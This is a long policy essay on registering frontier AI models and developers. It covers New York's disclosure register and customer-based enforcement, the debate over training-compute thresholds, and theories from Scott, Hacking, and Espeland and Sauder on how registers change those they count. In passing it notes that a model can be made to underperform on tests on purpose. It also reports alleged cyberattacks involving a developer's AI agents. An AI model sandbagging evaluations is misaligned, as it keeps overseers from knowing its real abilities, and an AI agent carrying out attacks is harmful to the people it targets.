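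A confidential register is also in some tension with Hadfield and colleagues' democratic argument. They argue that executives who answer only to shareholders should not be the only people able to see how such a consequential technology works. The register lets officials see this too, but voters still have to trust what officials tell them. Hadfield replies that the register is meant to inform the state, and that governments can adopt separate rules on public transparency alongside it. New York has done roughly this, with confidential summaries for DIGIT and transparency reports on developers' websites.

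Keeping the filings secret also depends on good security. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the American government's personnel office. They would leave data-centre locations out of the filing, partly because of the risk of a similar breach.

Their design would require one part of the register to be public, a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. Hadfield and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) both propose registering AI agents, which would tie each agent to a person or company that is accountable for it. Hadfield wants that record to be public too.

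### Making customers do the checking

The search page matters because McKernon and colleagues would rely more on customers than on fines to enforce the register. They borrow the idea from banks, which must verify who their customers are, and from American pharmacies, which must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. A government has a limited number of inspectors, but every business that buys access to a model would have its own reason to check that the model is registered.

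Suppose an insurance company wants to sort claims with a language model it rents through a cloud provider. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the proposed threshold, and never registered it.

Before signing, the insurer's staff search the registry for the model and find no entry. The model may be below every threshold and not need one, but the insurer cannot check because the relevant figures are confidential. So the insurer asks the developer for either a registration number or a written guarantee that the model does not need to be registered. If the model does need registration, the developer has to register it, lose the sale or lie. McKernon and colleagues expect guarantees like this to become normal contract terms.

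The cloud provider has the same problem on a larger scale, since it sells access to the model. If it drops the model from its catalogue, all its customers lose access at once. Suppose the developer earns $200 million a year from businesses that use the model. The developer would lose about $3.8 million for each week the model was off the market, compared with $7,000 for a week of New York's daily penalties.

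The same arrangement would let the government withdraw a model after registration. Hadfield gives the example of one developer reporting a dangerous ability that other developers have not yet tested for. Officials could then suspend a model's registration while they investigated. How quickly the suspension took effect would depend on how often customers checked the model's status. An insurer that checked once a year could go on using a suspended model for months, so Hadfield suggests that software might check each time it sends the model a request.

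If every call depended on the register, a breakdown would stop lawful business too. McKernon and colleagues suggest digital certificates like those browsers use to confirm a website's identity. A certificate valid for an hour would keep services running through a short breakdown but could delay a suspension by up to an hour. A harder problem is that the threat of suspension gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models, and none of these proposals requires any particular test.

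Developers could also easily deceive customers who run checks. If the developer falsely guaranteed that its model was below the threshold, the insurer could sue for breach of contract, but it would be unlikely to discover the lie by using the model. One reason, explained in Hadfield's own paper, is that an outsider who tests a company's private model over the internet cannot easily tell whether the company has changed it since, or which model answered a given request. A developer could therefore register one model and send some of its customers' requests to another.

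The law would also have to decide what a buyer should have known. The American hiring rules that McKernon and colleagues cite penalise employers who *knowingly* take on unauthorised workers. A similar test would protect an insurer that relied on a false guarantee, but it might also protect one that deliberately avoided asking.

Some users are not commercial customers. The 2023 proposal would have made it illegal for individuals to use an unregistered model. The 2024 version keeps penalties for individuals but concedes that prosecuting every member of the public would waste resources, and Hadfield's 2026 paper limits the penalties to commercial purchasers. The rule also does little to control downloaded models or models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

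The method works best on foreign developers, because a government may have no practical way to fine them but can penalise the domestic businesses that buy from them. No register now in law uses customers in quite this way. China's comes closest, because its lighter registration for apps is open only to companies that build on a model that has already been filed, which gives them a reason to check that it has.

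### What Hadfield changed in 2026

Hadfield's 2026 paper keeps the basic design but gives a different reason for it. She describes registration as a way to make AI "legible" to the state, borrowing the political scientist James Scott's term. Early states mapped land and imposed surnames so that officials could work out who owed tax. She argues that a modern government similarly needs to know which frontier models exist before it can decide whether they need regulating.

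She thinks AI is unusually hard for officials to examine. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, and can use public science to predict how either will behave. Patents also require inventors to publish how their inventions work, but frontier AI developers rely on trade secrets instead, and universities cannot afford to train comparable models. Someone testing a finished chatbot still cannot see how often the public asks it about self-harm or which filters its developer has added.

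This reasoning changes how a government would set the threshold. McKernon and colleagues want to list the models that could do serious harm, so they set lower thresholds for dangerous fields such as biology. Hadfield says the original threshold, just above GPT-4, marked the point where the state could no longer see what developers were building, not an estimate of where the danger starts. Officials who accept her reasoning don't have to decide whether AI could destroy humanity, which some scientists fear and others find ridiculous. They need only agree that the government knows too little to judge.

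If the threshold for registration is based on what officials don't know, it should change as they learn. The case for registering a large model would be weak if its developer had published everything about it, while the case for registering a small, secret model might be strong. Compute does not measure secrecy, so Hadfield's reason for the register fits a compute threshold less well than the reason it replaced.

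Hadfield also asks for more than the 2024 proposal by including the sources of training data in the basic filing. McKernon and colleagues would not at first require developers to name these sources, because they expected strong resistance.

### How much depends on checking the entries

Supporters claim that registration shows the state who is building frontier models, lets the law assign duties to identifiable parties, and makes later measures possible. Some of these claims depend much more than others on whether anyone verifies the filings.

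Officials can easily confirm that the developers that file exist by comparing each company's name and tax number with records they already hold. Checking that no developer is missing from the register takes much more work and requires outside evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or technical checks on training runs. This is manageable for companies, because the Department of Commerce expected no more than 15 to pass its thresholds. It is harder to check that no models are missing, especially ones that a developer has never announced.

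Contact details need less verification than anything else in a register, because officials find out whether they are correct whenever they use them. New York requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that duty works better if DIGIT knows whom to call and a named employee knows to expect the call. Officials don't need parameter counts or test results for this purpose, so New York's short form is enough. The main limit is that a register has contact details only for developers who have registered.

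The claim about later measures is the hardest to assess, because registration could support those measures in several ways. A register can give a government trained staff, secure systems and an established contact at each developer even if some of its figures are wrong. But if legislators use those figures to decide which models need an audit or a licence, errors in the filings can make the law cover the wrong models. To suspend a dangerous model, a government must also be certain which model a company is running.

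Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a broader version of this argument. He and his co-author Christoph Winter think governments should avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity to regulate well in case AI becomes far more powerful. Their top priority is light information-gathering powers, including reporting requirements, which they believe do little to hinder innovation. Bullock acknowledges that a libertarian might worry that a government with this capacity will imagine problems to use it on. He cannot rule out abuse, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

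That capacity requires money as well as legal authority. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. A government with too few staff to read its register would still have the addresses, but the register would do little to prepare it for more demanding oversight.

### The argument for covering training and internal use

The 2023 proposal was meant to identify who was training the most sophisticated models, but its main sanction applied only when someone deployed or used one. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register before public release. They accept that governments should eventually have visibility into development too, but think this would require far more public infrastructure.

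The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for registering models before release. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the allegations are right, the danger arose during development and testing, when there are no customers to check anything and a register of released models would not apply. The suit also shows the limits of the argument about addresses, because California knew whom to sue without a register like New York's.

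Duties to report incidents don't fully close this gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The company also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article suggests that part of the reason may be uncertainty about the scope of the duty, which depends on one definition. A duty to register large training runs would depend on a clearer criterion, the amount of compute. Officials who already knew about a model could also ask questions without waiting for its developer to decide that an event counted as an incident.

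Registration in two steps would answer much of the objection that early filings contain too little information. A developer could give its name, a contact and the planned compute before training, then add test results before giving staff or outsiders wide access to the model. Under a similar American rule, which the Commerce Department never finalized, developers would have answered repeated questions about the same project.

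Enforcement would be harder, because an internal model has no customers. A government could instead require cloud companies to check registration, and penalise those that ran very large training jobs for unregistered developers. This would not cover developers that own their chips, so for them the state would have to rely on fines and its own inspectors.

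## The case that registration adds little or does harm

A register is useful only if the law behind it picks out the right models or developers. Most laws and proposals select them by training compute, which many critics think is a poor guide to danger. Other critics worry about what officials will do with a register, who might steal it, or how many registers a company will have to join.

### Whether training compute measures danger

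The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that small models often outperform larger ones, so compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to ability. Better data and training methods also make models more capable, and a count of operations doesn't measure either. She saw no clear scientific justification for a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and warned that any fixed number could quickly go out of date.

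The same year, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* defended thresholds as a first filter. Officials would use compute to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do about them after a closer look. Some errors are acceptable in such a filter, because catching a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary assessment. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the defence works only if officials have another way to find the models the filter misses.

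Heim later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. He and his co-authors, who do not speak for the Commission, answer Hooker point by point. They give four reasons for using compute: ability tends to rise with it, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud companies can help check it, and it directs attention to the developers with the most money. They think the alternatives are worse overall. For instance, standard tests measure ability more directly, but nobody can get the scores before training, the scores vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

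Erben and colleagues concede that the link between training compute and ability has weakened. One reason is that developers can now get better results by using more compute for inference, which is when the model is run for a user. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task in 20 per cent of attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and a test program picks out any correct one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. This makes the model much more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, with no change in its training compute.

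Erben and colleagues would leave this extra computing out of the total because it usually happens after the developer has handed the model over, but they would count it when the developer uses the same techniques during training. Their reason for leaving it out is weak when the developer itself sells the extra computing as part of the product, as OpenAI did with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

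Distillation weakens the link further, because the European count leaves out the compute of the larger model. Training data written by other models causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a public collection of training data that 17 models helped to create, many of them with undisclosed compute. They would treat the compute used to generate such data as part of making a dataset, separate from training. The Commission's guidelines count it as training compute if the data is not publicly accessible, so the same model could be above the threshold by one method and below it by the other.

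Training is also getting cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, and say the price of computing falls by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year. On the same basis, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, falling to $7 million in a little under eight years if the trend holds. A fixed threshold therefore gradually covers developers with less money. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the threshold misses more of the capable models.

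The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold, which gives it a way to catch models the threshold misses. It can base the decision on evaluations of the model's abilities, its number of users, how far it can scale and which tools it can use. Erben and colleagues rely heavily on this power in their reply to Hooker, arguing that it removes the need to lower the threshold whenever smaller models become dangerous.

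This reply works well for models that are already famous. But the provider of a smaller model does not have to report its compute, so officials have to learn about the model some other way. They are unlikely to hear about one that a company has only just trained.

New York has less room to correct a badly placed threshold because the 10^26 operations figure is part of the act's definition of a frontier model. DIGIT can recommend changes to the legislature in its yearly reports, but a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay outside the act until the legislature amended it.

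### Where Europe should put its threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 200 or more. They would rather officials concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

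The Commission's small staff is a reason for a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before its powers took effect. With 20 models above the threshold, the unit would have nearly two people per model, and with 200 it would have one person for every five or six.

Whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the leading models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to find every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. Suppose training a model to a certain level of skill at cyberattacks took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and better methods halve the requirement every year. The same skill would take 10^25 operations in 2026 and 2.5 × 10^24 in 2028. A threshold of 10^25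 would cover the first models with this skill but miss the later ones, and a threshold of 10^26 could miss them all.

Erben and colleagues favour identifying the leading models. They argue that a model that was once risky may stop being so as society builds defences. This seems plausible for software flaws that companies can repair, but less so for biological weapons. The argument is also hard to reconcile with their reply to Hooker on data quality, which is that the threshold should reflect any improvement that yields more ability from less compute. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but they propose raising it.

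They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of its size, with reviews twice a year. If the largest run used 8 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 8 × 10^25. This would keep the class small without a new political argument each time. But a model could leave the class simply because a competitor had trained a bigger one, and a developer planning a run could not be sure which threshold would apply when the run finished.

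The European Commission has been considering a change to the threshold for "systemic" AI models since at least the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to contest a model's classification as systemic. The AI Act already lets providers contest it when they notify the Commission of the model.

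The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not require reopening the AI Act. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, and the criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is odd if designation is supposed to make up for the threshold's mistakes, because designation depends on those criteria.

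By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the existing one within months. The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 in late November. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November and discussed recent technological developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no change to the threshold in its summary of the meeting.

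Moving the threshold would not show whether the reported figures are true, because a developer willing to understate its compute can do so as easily at 10^26 as at 10^25. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the AI Act's strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims.

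### Registering companies instead of models

Some of these difficulties come from treating a model as a fixed object that the law can count. Erben and colleagues describe how hard this has become, because developers update their models often, merge several into one, and continue training after release. Each legal definition also gives developers a reason to choose designs that meet its wording but avoid its purpose. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their study's own problems illustrate the challenges of a "model-focused" approach.

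In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to large developers rather than to individual models. A company's safety depends not only on any one model but also on who can access the weights, how staff use unreleased systems, and whether managers act on warnings. Duties on the company can cover all of this, and officials do not have to decide whether an update has created a new model. They also discuss using a company's spending on AI research and development as the threshold, which would cover well-funded laboratories with little to sell that New York's revenue test can miss.

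New York and California already do much of what registration would do. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that large developers in New York must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. Developers must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. California's law has the same requirement.

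But compute still decides who is covered, because both laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that built a very capable model with less compute would be outside both, whatever its revenue. Even for a registered company, some duties depend on the size of the model. If it releases a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, and training the smaller one took fewer than 10^26 operations, the act's definition suggests that no transparency report is due.

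A register of companies alone would not show officials which model was involved in an accident. A combined register could require companies above a certain size to file and to list their models. This would still require a definition of a model, but mistakes in that definition would matter less, because a company that counted two models as one would still be covered.

### Whether a register becomes a licence

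Bullock acknowledges the libertarian worry that a government able to regulate AI will find reasons to do it. This worry has some basis, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats advance notice of training runs as a possible first step towards official approval.

New York bans developers from operating without a current statement, but a developer can go ahead once it has filed and paid, so the ban does not work like a licensing requirement. DWT describes no power to reject a complete and truthful statement, and none of the items it lists requires a model to be safe.

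The word "current" could cause more trouble than the ban. Suppose a privately held developer raises money from a new investor who takes a 6 per cent stake, large enough that the developer must name the investor. The developer's statement is now out of date, presumably in a material way, so on a strict reading it cannot legally operate its models in New York until it files a new statement. Filing the same day would solve the problem, and the penalty for a short delay is small. Still, a company could break the ban through a clerical mistake unrelated to its models.

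The critics have a stronger argument about what could come later. The act lets the department adopt rules as needed, and according to the legal news site Mondaq, these may include additional reporting or publication requirements. Because of the ban, any new question on the form becomes a condition of operating in the state. If DIGIT asked for the results of tests for dangerous abilities, for example, developers would have to supply them, or admit that they had none, before they could lawfully proceed. Even this would fall short of a licence as long as officials had to accept an honest answer. Giving them the power to refuse one would probably require a new statute, which the legislature would have to debate openly.

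China's national filing works much like a licence, so calling a procedure "filing" gives developers little protection. The Chinese case is weaker evidence that registers gradually turn into licences, because China's generative AI rules required a security assessment from the start.

### Whether a central file invites theft

McKernon and colleagues raised the risk of theft as an objection to their own proposal. The risk depends on what the office stores. Someone who stole New York's disclosure statements would get company names, addresses, owners and contacts. Much of this is public or easy to find, although a list of named contacts would help someone pose as a state official and trick a developer's staff.

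DIGIT will also receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. An attacker could learn from these documents what an unreleased model can do or how its controls failed. The office must restrict access to them, but each copy it shares with another public body adds a place from which they could be stolen.

In Europe, filings detailed enough for officials to check would also be useful to competitors if they leaked. Besides the estimate of compute, Erben and colleagues would have providers report the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, how fully they expect to use those chips, and basic facts about the model's design. Officials could use these details to recalculate the estimate. Erben and colleagues also suggest an initial notice three to four weeks before training begins. A competitor who obtained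 this information would learn that a large model was coming, how large it was, and roughly when training would end.

Regulators can reduce the risk by leaving the details with the developer. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, providers keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office on request. A thief who broke into the Office's system would therefore find the notices and any documents officials had requested, but not a complete file on every model. The drawback is that officials must ask first, which gives a dishonest developer time to alter its documents before handing them over.

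None of these registers holds the model weights. A spy who wants to run a model must still steal it from the developer, which already needs strong security for that reason. Some details are also already public. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced its purchase of 350,000 advanced AI chips. Theft from the register is a minor objection when the register is as thin as New York's, but a serious one for the fuller registers that Hadfield and McKernon want.

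### Overlapping state laws and small developers

The Trump administration wants AI companies to face one light national standard instead of a different law in each state. The president's December 2025 order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". His later National Policy Framework for AI calls on Congress to override such laws, including those that regulate AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

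New York's governor shared some of the concern. When Hochul signed the first version of the act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the final version copies many of California's definitions. The remaining differences are mostly manageable. A developer can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents with one procedure built around New York's shorter deadline, although the early report will contain less information. These differences could grow, because New York's office has broad power to write new rules and California's agency does not.

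Registration itself should be among the easier duties to repeat in each state. American companies that do business in several states already file their names, addresses and agents in each. If all fifty states copied New York's form, a few employees at each developer could renew the 25 or so statements due each year and update any that changed.

New York's charges to registered developers for its office could be a bigger problem, because the statute doesn't set the formula. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally. Each pays $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.001 per cent for one with $100 billion. If fifty states did the same, each company would owe $50 million a year, which is about a tenth of the smaller company's revenue and 0.05 per cent of the larger one's. Splitting the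 cost in proportion to revenue would remove most of the larger company's advantage.

The claim that registration protects incumbents is weak for companies below New York's revenue threshold. They don't register or pay towards the state's office, and those that train frontier models have only the act's basic reporting duties. Businesses that only use, host or build products on other companies' models are not frontier developers. A company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on 10^26 operations can also afford the paperwork. The claim is stronger in Europe, where there is no revenue test and the duties that follow notification include evaluations, risk assessment and cybersecurity. This is one reason France and Germany asked for a higher threshold.

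Congress could end the overlap by creating a federal register that replaces the state ones. But the administration's order and framework target the state laws, and overriding those laws without creating a federal register would leave the United States with no mandatory list of frontier developers.

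## The case that counting changes those who are counted

Some social theorists argue that official lists change the people and organizations on them. Most supporters and critics of AI registration instead treat a register as a record of companies or models that would be much the same without it. The theorists drew their evidence from peasants, psychiatric patients and law schools, and none of them wrote about AI. AI governance writers have borrowed parts of the argument but do not appear to have applied all of it to registers of developers, so extending it to such registers is an inference.

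### Legibility

Hadfield's word "legible" comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott used it to describe how governments sort people, land and property into standard categories so that officials can count, tax and manage them from a distance. Like Hadfield, he thought states need to do this, since a government has to be able to find people to vaccinate them. But he also argued that governments tend to reshape the world to fit their categories, and this part of his argument is missing from the case for AI registers.

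His main example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians then calculated the wood in a standard tree of each size, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

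Up to this point the foresters had only described the forest. They then cleared the underbrush and replanted with a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. The new forest was much easier to measure with the tables, but it was useless to peasants who had relied on the old one for grazing, food and medicines. The first crop of spruce grew extremely well, but later ones did not. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent after two or three generations.

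Taxpayers, unlike trees, can respond to the categories applied to them. In the 1790s France began to tax houses by their doors and windows, on the theory that bigger houses have more of them. An assessor could count the openings without going inside. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible. The government could recover the lost revenue by charging more for each opening, but Scott says that having fewer openings harmed rural health for more than a century.

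The tax is the closer parallel to a compute threshold, because both rely on an easily measured stand-in that the assessed party controls. Suppose two houses have the same floor space and eight windows each, and one owner bricks up four. The assessor's figures would then show that house as half the size of the other. In the same way, a developer who needs less compute for an equally capable model would look smaller on paper.

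Scott also explains why official categories last. Courts, land offices and the police act on what is in the file, so a person defending a claim to land needs a deed, and a mistake in the deed can matter more than an unrecorded fact. An AI category could last for the same reason. If insurers, government buyers and other states adopted New York's definition of a large frontier developer, a company would carry that label in dealings unrelated to New York's register.

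But a map has this effect only if someone has the power to enforce it, and Scott gives many cases of people resisting. The French nobility and clergy blocked a national land survey in 1679. Some Russian peasants registered their scattered strips of land as consolidated farms and kept farming the strips as before. AI developers have lawyers, lobbyists and friendly governments, so they are better able to resist than most of the people in his book.

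The catastrophes Scott describes, such as Soviet collectivisation, combined simplified categories with extreme confidence in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to object. He calls the categories by themselves "unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", so the book does not imply that a register of AI companies would end in disaster.

### The looping effect

Scott mostly describes officials changing things from above, while the philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people change themselves after being classified. Hacking (2007) traces the idea to a talk he gave at Stanford in 1983 and published in 1986 as "Making Up People". He developed it in a 1995 essay on the "looping effects of human kinds".

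In the later of his two essays titled *Making Up People*, written for the London Review of Books, Ian Hacking calls the people experts study "moving targets". Experts define a class of people, such as the obese or the homeless, to help or control them. The people in the class learn what others expect of them and change how they act or see themselves. The original description then fits them less well, so the experts have to revise it.

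One of Hacking's main cases is multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s and did so much more often in the 1980s. Patients learned from therapists, television and each other how someone with the condition behaves, and later patients reported many more personalities than earlier ones had. American psychiatrists eventually redefined and renamed the diagnosis. Hacking thought the classification had helped create a way of being a person that hadn't existed before. He wasn't arguing that the patients were pretending.

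A company doesn't have a self-image in the way a patient does, though its managers and staff may have one on its behalf. Allen (2021) notes that most of the standard examples are kinds of human beings, but her account of the loop also includes changes in the environment of those classified, which makes it easier to apply to companies. If a start-up joined New York's register, its managers might feel no different, but large customers might start asking for its safety framework, and job applicants might take it more seriously. The start-up would then hire people to deal with the questions. After a few years, registered companies would have much in common besides their compute and revenue, and legislators might rewrite the definition to match.

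Laimann (2020) argues in *Capricious Kinds* that many such classes combine an underlying set of traits with a social status attached to it, which makes their members' behaviour hard to predict. "Large frontier developer" combines the traits of having trained a big model and earned a lot of money with whatever status the law and other people attach to them. Feedback from that status could make the class more stable, if registered companies grow alike because everyone treats them alike, or less stable, if they restructure to escape the label.

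Philosophers disagree about how far looping goes. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that classes with a biological basis stay stable and support reliable predictions even when the people in them react to the label. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is probably their dependence on huge numbers of chips, which no change of label will remove. Hacking said from the start that he saw no reason to expect any two cases to unfold in the same way, so a legislator cannot predict from his theory alone what a particular register will do.

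### Law schools and their ranking

The best evidence about organisations comes from American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990, using a formula that combines reputation surveys with figures such as entering students' test scores, graduates' employment and the school's resources. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the ranking to study reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by being measured. They relied largely on more than a hundred interviews with deans, professors and administrators.

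They identified two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a measure in ways that make it come true. Suppose two nearly identical schools rank 50th and 51st, and many applicants look only at the top 50. Applicants with high test scores choose the school in 50th place. Its next class has better scores than the other school's, so the following year's ranking shows a bigger gap, which now reflects a real difference between the schools.

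Espeland and Sauder found that earlier rankings influenced reputation surveys as well as applicants, since the lawyers and academics who fill in the surveys know little about most law schools and may rely on the previous year's rankings. Universities also used the rankings when deciding how much money to give their law schools. The schools then became more like the kind of school the ranking formula rated highly.

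The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning differences in kind into differences of amount on a single scale. One school may teach working adults in the evening, while another trains public defenders and a third produces academic research. Without a common scale, it makes little sense to ask which is ahead. The ranking gives each a score, which puts one eleven places above another and shows a dean which schools to overtake. Because the scale is a rank, a school can fall without getting worse if others improve. Anything outside the formula, such as a low-cost education for local students, does not count toward a school's rank.

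The effects were of three main types:

- **Budgets.** Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and away from those with financial need. They also spent more on brochures aimed at the people who fill in the reputation surveys.
- **Everyday work.** Admissions staff gave more weight to test scores, and careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs.
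- **Gaming.** Some schools moved students with low scores into part-time or probationary programmes whose scores did not count. Others gave their own graduates temporary jobs or discouraged professors from taking leave in the term when the magazine counted staff.

Most of the people running the schools thought the ranking was a poor measure. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) explains that schools still couldn't ignore it, because applicants, alumni and employers responded to changes in rank. Reactions inside schools ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal.

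Interviews are good evidence of how the ranking influenced people's decisions, since a dean can explain why a scholarship budget changed. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed schools overall. Almost every school was ranked at the same time, so there is no similar unranked group to compare them with. Some deans may also have blamed the magazine for decisions they wanted to make anyway.

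### How much carries over to AI developers

The law-school ranking gave every school a public position that applicants could compare. No AI register now in law does this. New York's public list will have no scores, the EU keeps its compute estimates confidential, and China's filing numbers don't measure anything. These registers therefore provide little basis for commensuration so far, at least among the companies themselves, and the confidential register that McKernon and colleagues propose would provide little more.

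Even a list of names can be enough to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If buyers came to see New York's list as a guide to serious AI companies, the companies on it would win more business and could afford to train bigger models. A company just below the revenue threshold might then want to register but be unable to.

The incentives also differ, because a law school always wants a higher rank, while a higher compute figure can bring a developer legal duties as well as prestige. A company that wants to impress investors may talk up the size of its training run in public and choose the lowest defensible estimate when it notifies the European Commission.

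AI companies also compared themselves with each other long before anyone proposed a register. They publish test scores when they release a model, and some, like Meta, announce large purchases of chips. A register that contains only what competitors already know can hardly create a rivalry. It could affect rivalry where public information is missing or unreliable, for example by replacing rumours about a competitor's training run with an official figure.

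A further weakness is that Scott, Hacking, and Espeland and Sauder all chose cases in which classification had visible effects. Many official categories probably go unnoticed in files, and few books discuss them. Scott mentions land taxes that people evaded until the taxes became dead letters. He also admits that anyone with a new way of seeing is tempted to look at everything through it.

### Two predictions

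These theories are useful for judging AI registers only if their predictions about registers could turn out to be false. There are two such predictions, and either could be true of a register without the other.

**Categories harden into boundaries.** This prediction comes mainly from Scott. Officials choose a threshold for convenience, other institutions start using it in ways the law never required, and companies on either side of it become less alike. Differences in legally required paperwork do not count as evidence, because they exist from the first day. It would support the prediction if insurers charged companies with $450 million and $550 million in revenue almost the same premium before New York's register opened, but very different premiums five years later, even though the companies' safety records were equally good.

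The prediction would look weaker if only the regulator used the category, if companies just above and just below the threshold remained as similar as before, and if they crossed it in both directions without reorganising. The clearest test would come if legislators moved the threshold. Companies that stay small only to avoid a duty should adjust to the new figure fairly quickly. If customers and investors kept using the old one, the category would have become established independently of the law.

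Hacking's theory points to a different result, looping without a fixed boundary, in which companies keep changing in response to the definition and legislators keep having to rewrite it. Frequent rewriting should count against hardening, because the theory that registers change people would be too easy to confirm if both outcomes supported it. Few AI developers will be near any threshold for years, so the better evidence for now comes from much larger populations, such as people whom a census sorts by ethnicity.

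**A common scale creates competition.** This prediction comes from the law-school study and applies when a register records comparable figures for developers, competitors or customers can see them, and a better figure brings some reward. Developers would then probably put more effort into what the register measures and less into similar things it leaves out. For example, if a public register listed training compute but not spending on safety tests, registered companies would probably shift money from tests to compute faster than similar companies outside the register.

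The prediction would fail if both groups shifted their spending at the same rate, since the cause would then be the market or the technology. It would also fail if rivalry grew as much under a confidential register as under a public one, because companies can't compete over figures they never see. Researchers can use formal models of races between AI developers to predict how rivals would respond to such figures, but only comparisons like these could show that a register had motivated them.

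## Whether registers are complete, accurate and used

The basic purpose of a register is to give officials information that they lacked and can act on, and a register could fail at this even if it reshaped the AI industry. AI registers are too new for anyone to have measured how well they do this. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from governments' lists of their own software, so applying it to AI developers takes some inference. The closest to a direct test is in the EU, where the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions in August 2026.

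### Clinical trials

Medical researchers could once leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result, or measure many outcomes and report only the favourable ones. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If researchers must publicly name their main outcome before they enrol patients, the chance of a false success on that outcome stays at 5 per cent, and readers can see when the published paper features a different one.

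The American government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many trial sponsors ignored it. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading medical journals, announced that its members would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. The rule covered trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 entries in May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73 per cent in under five months.

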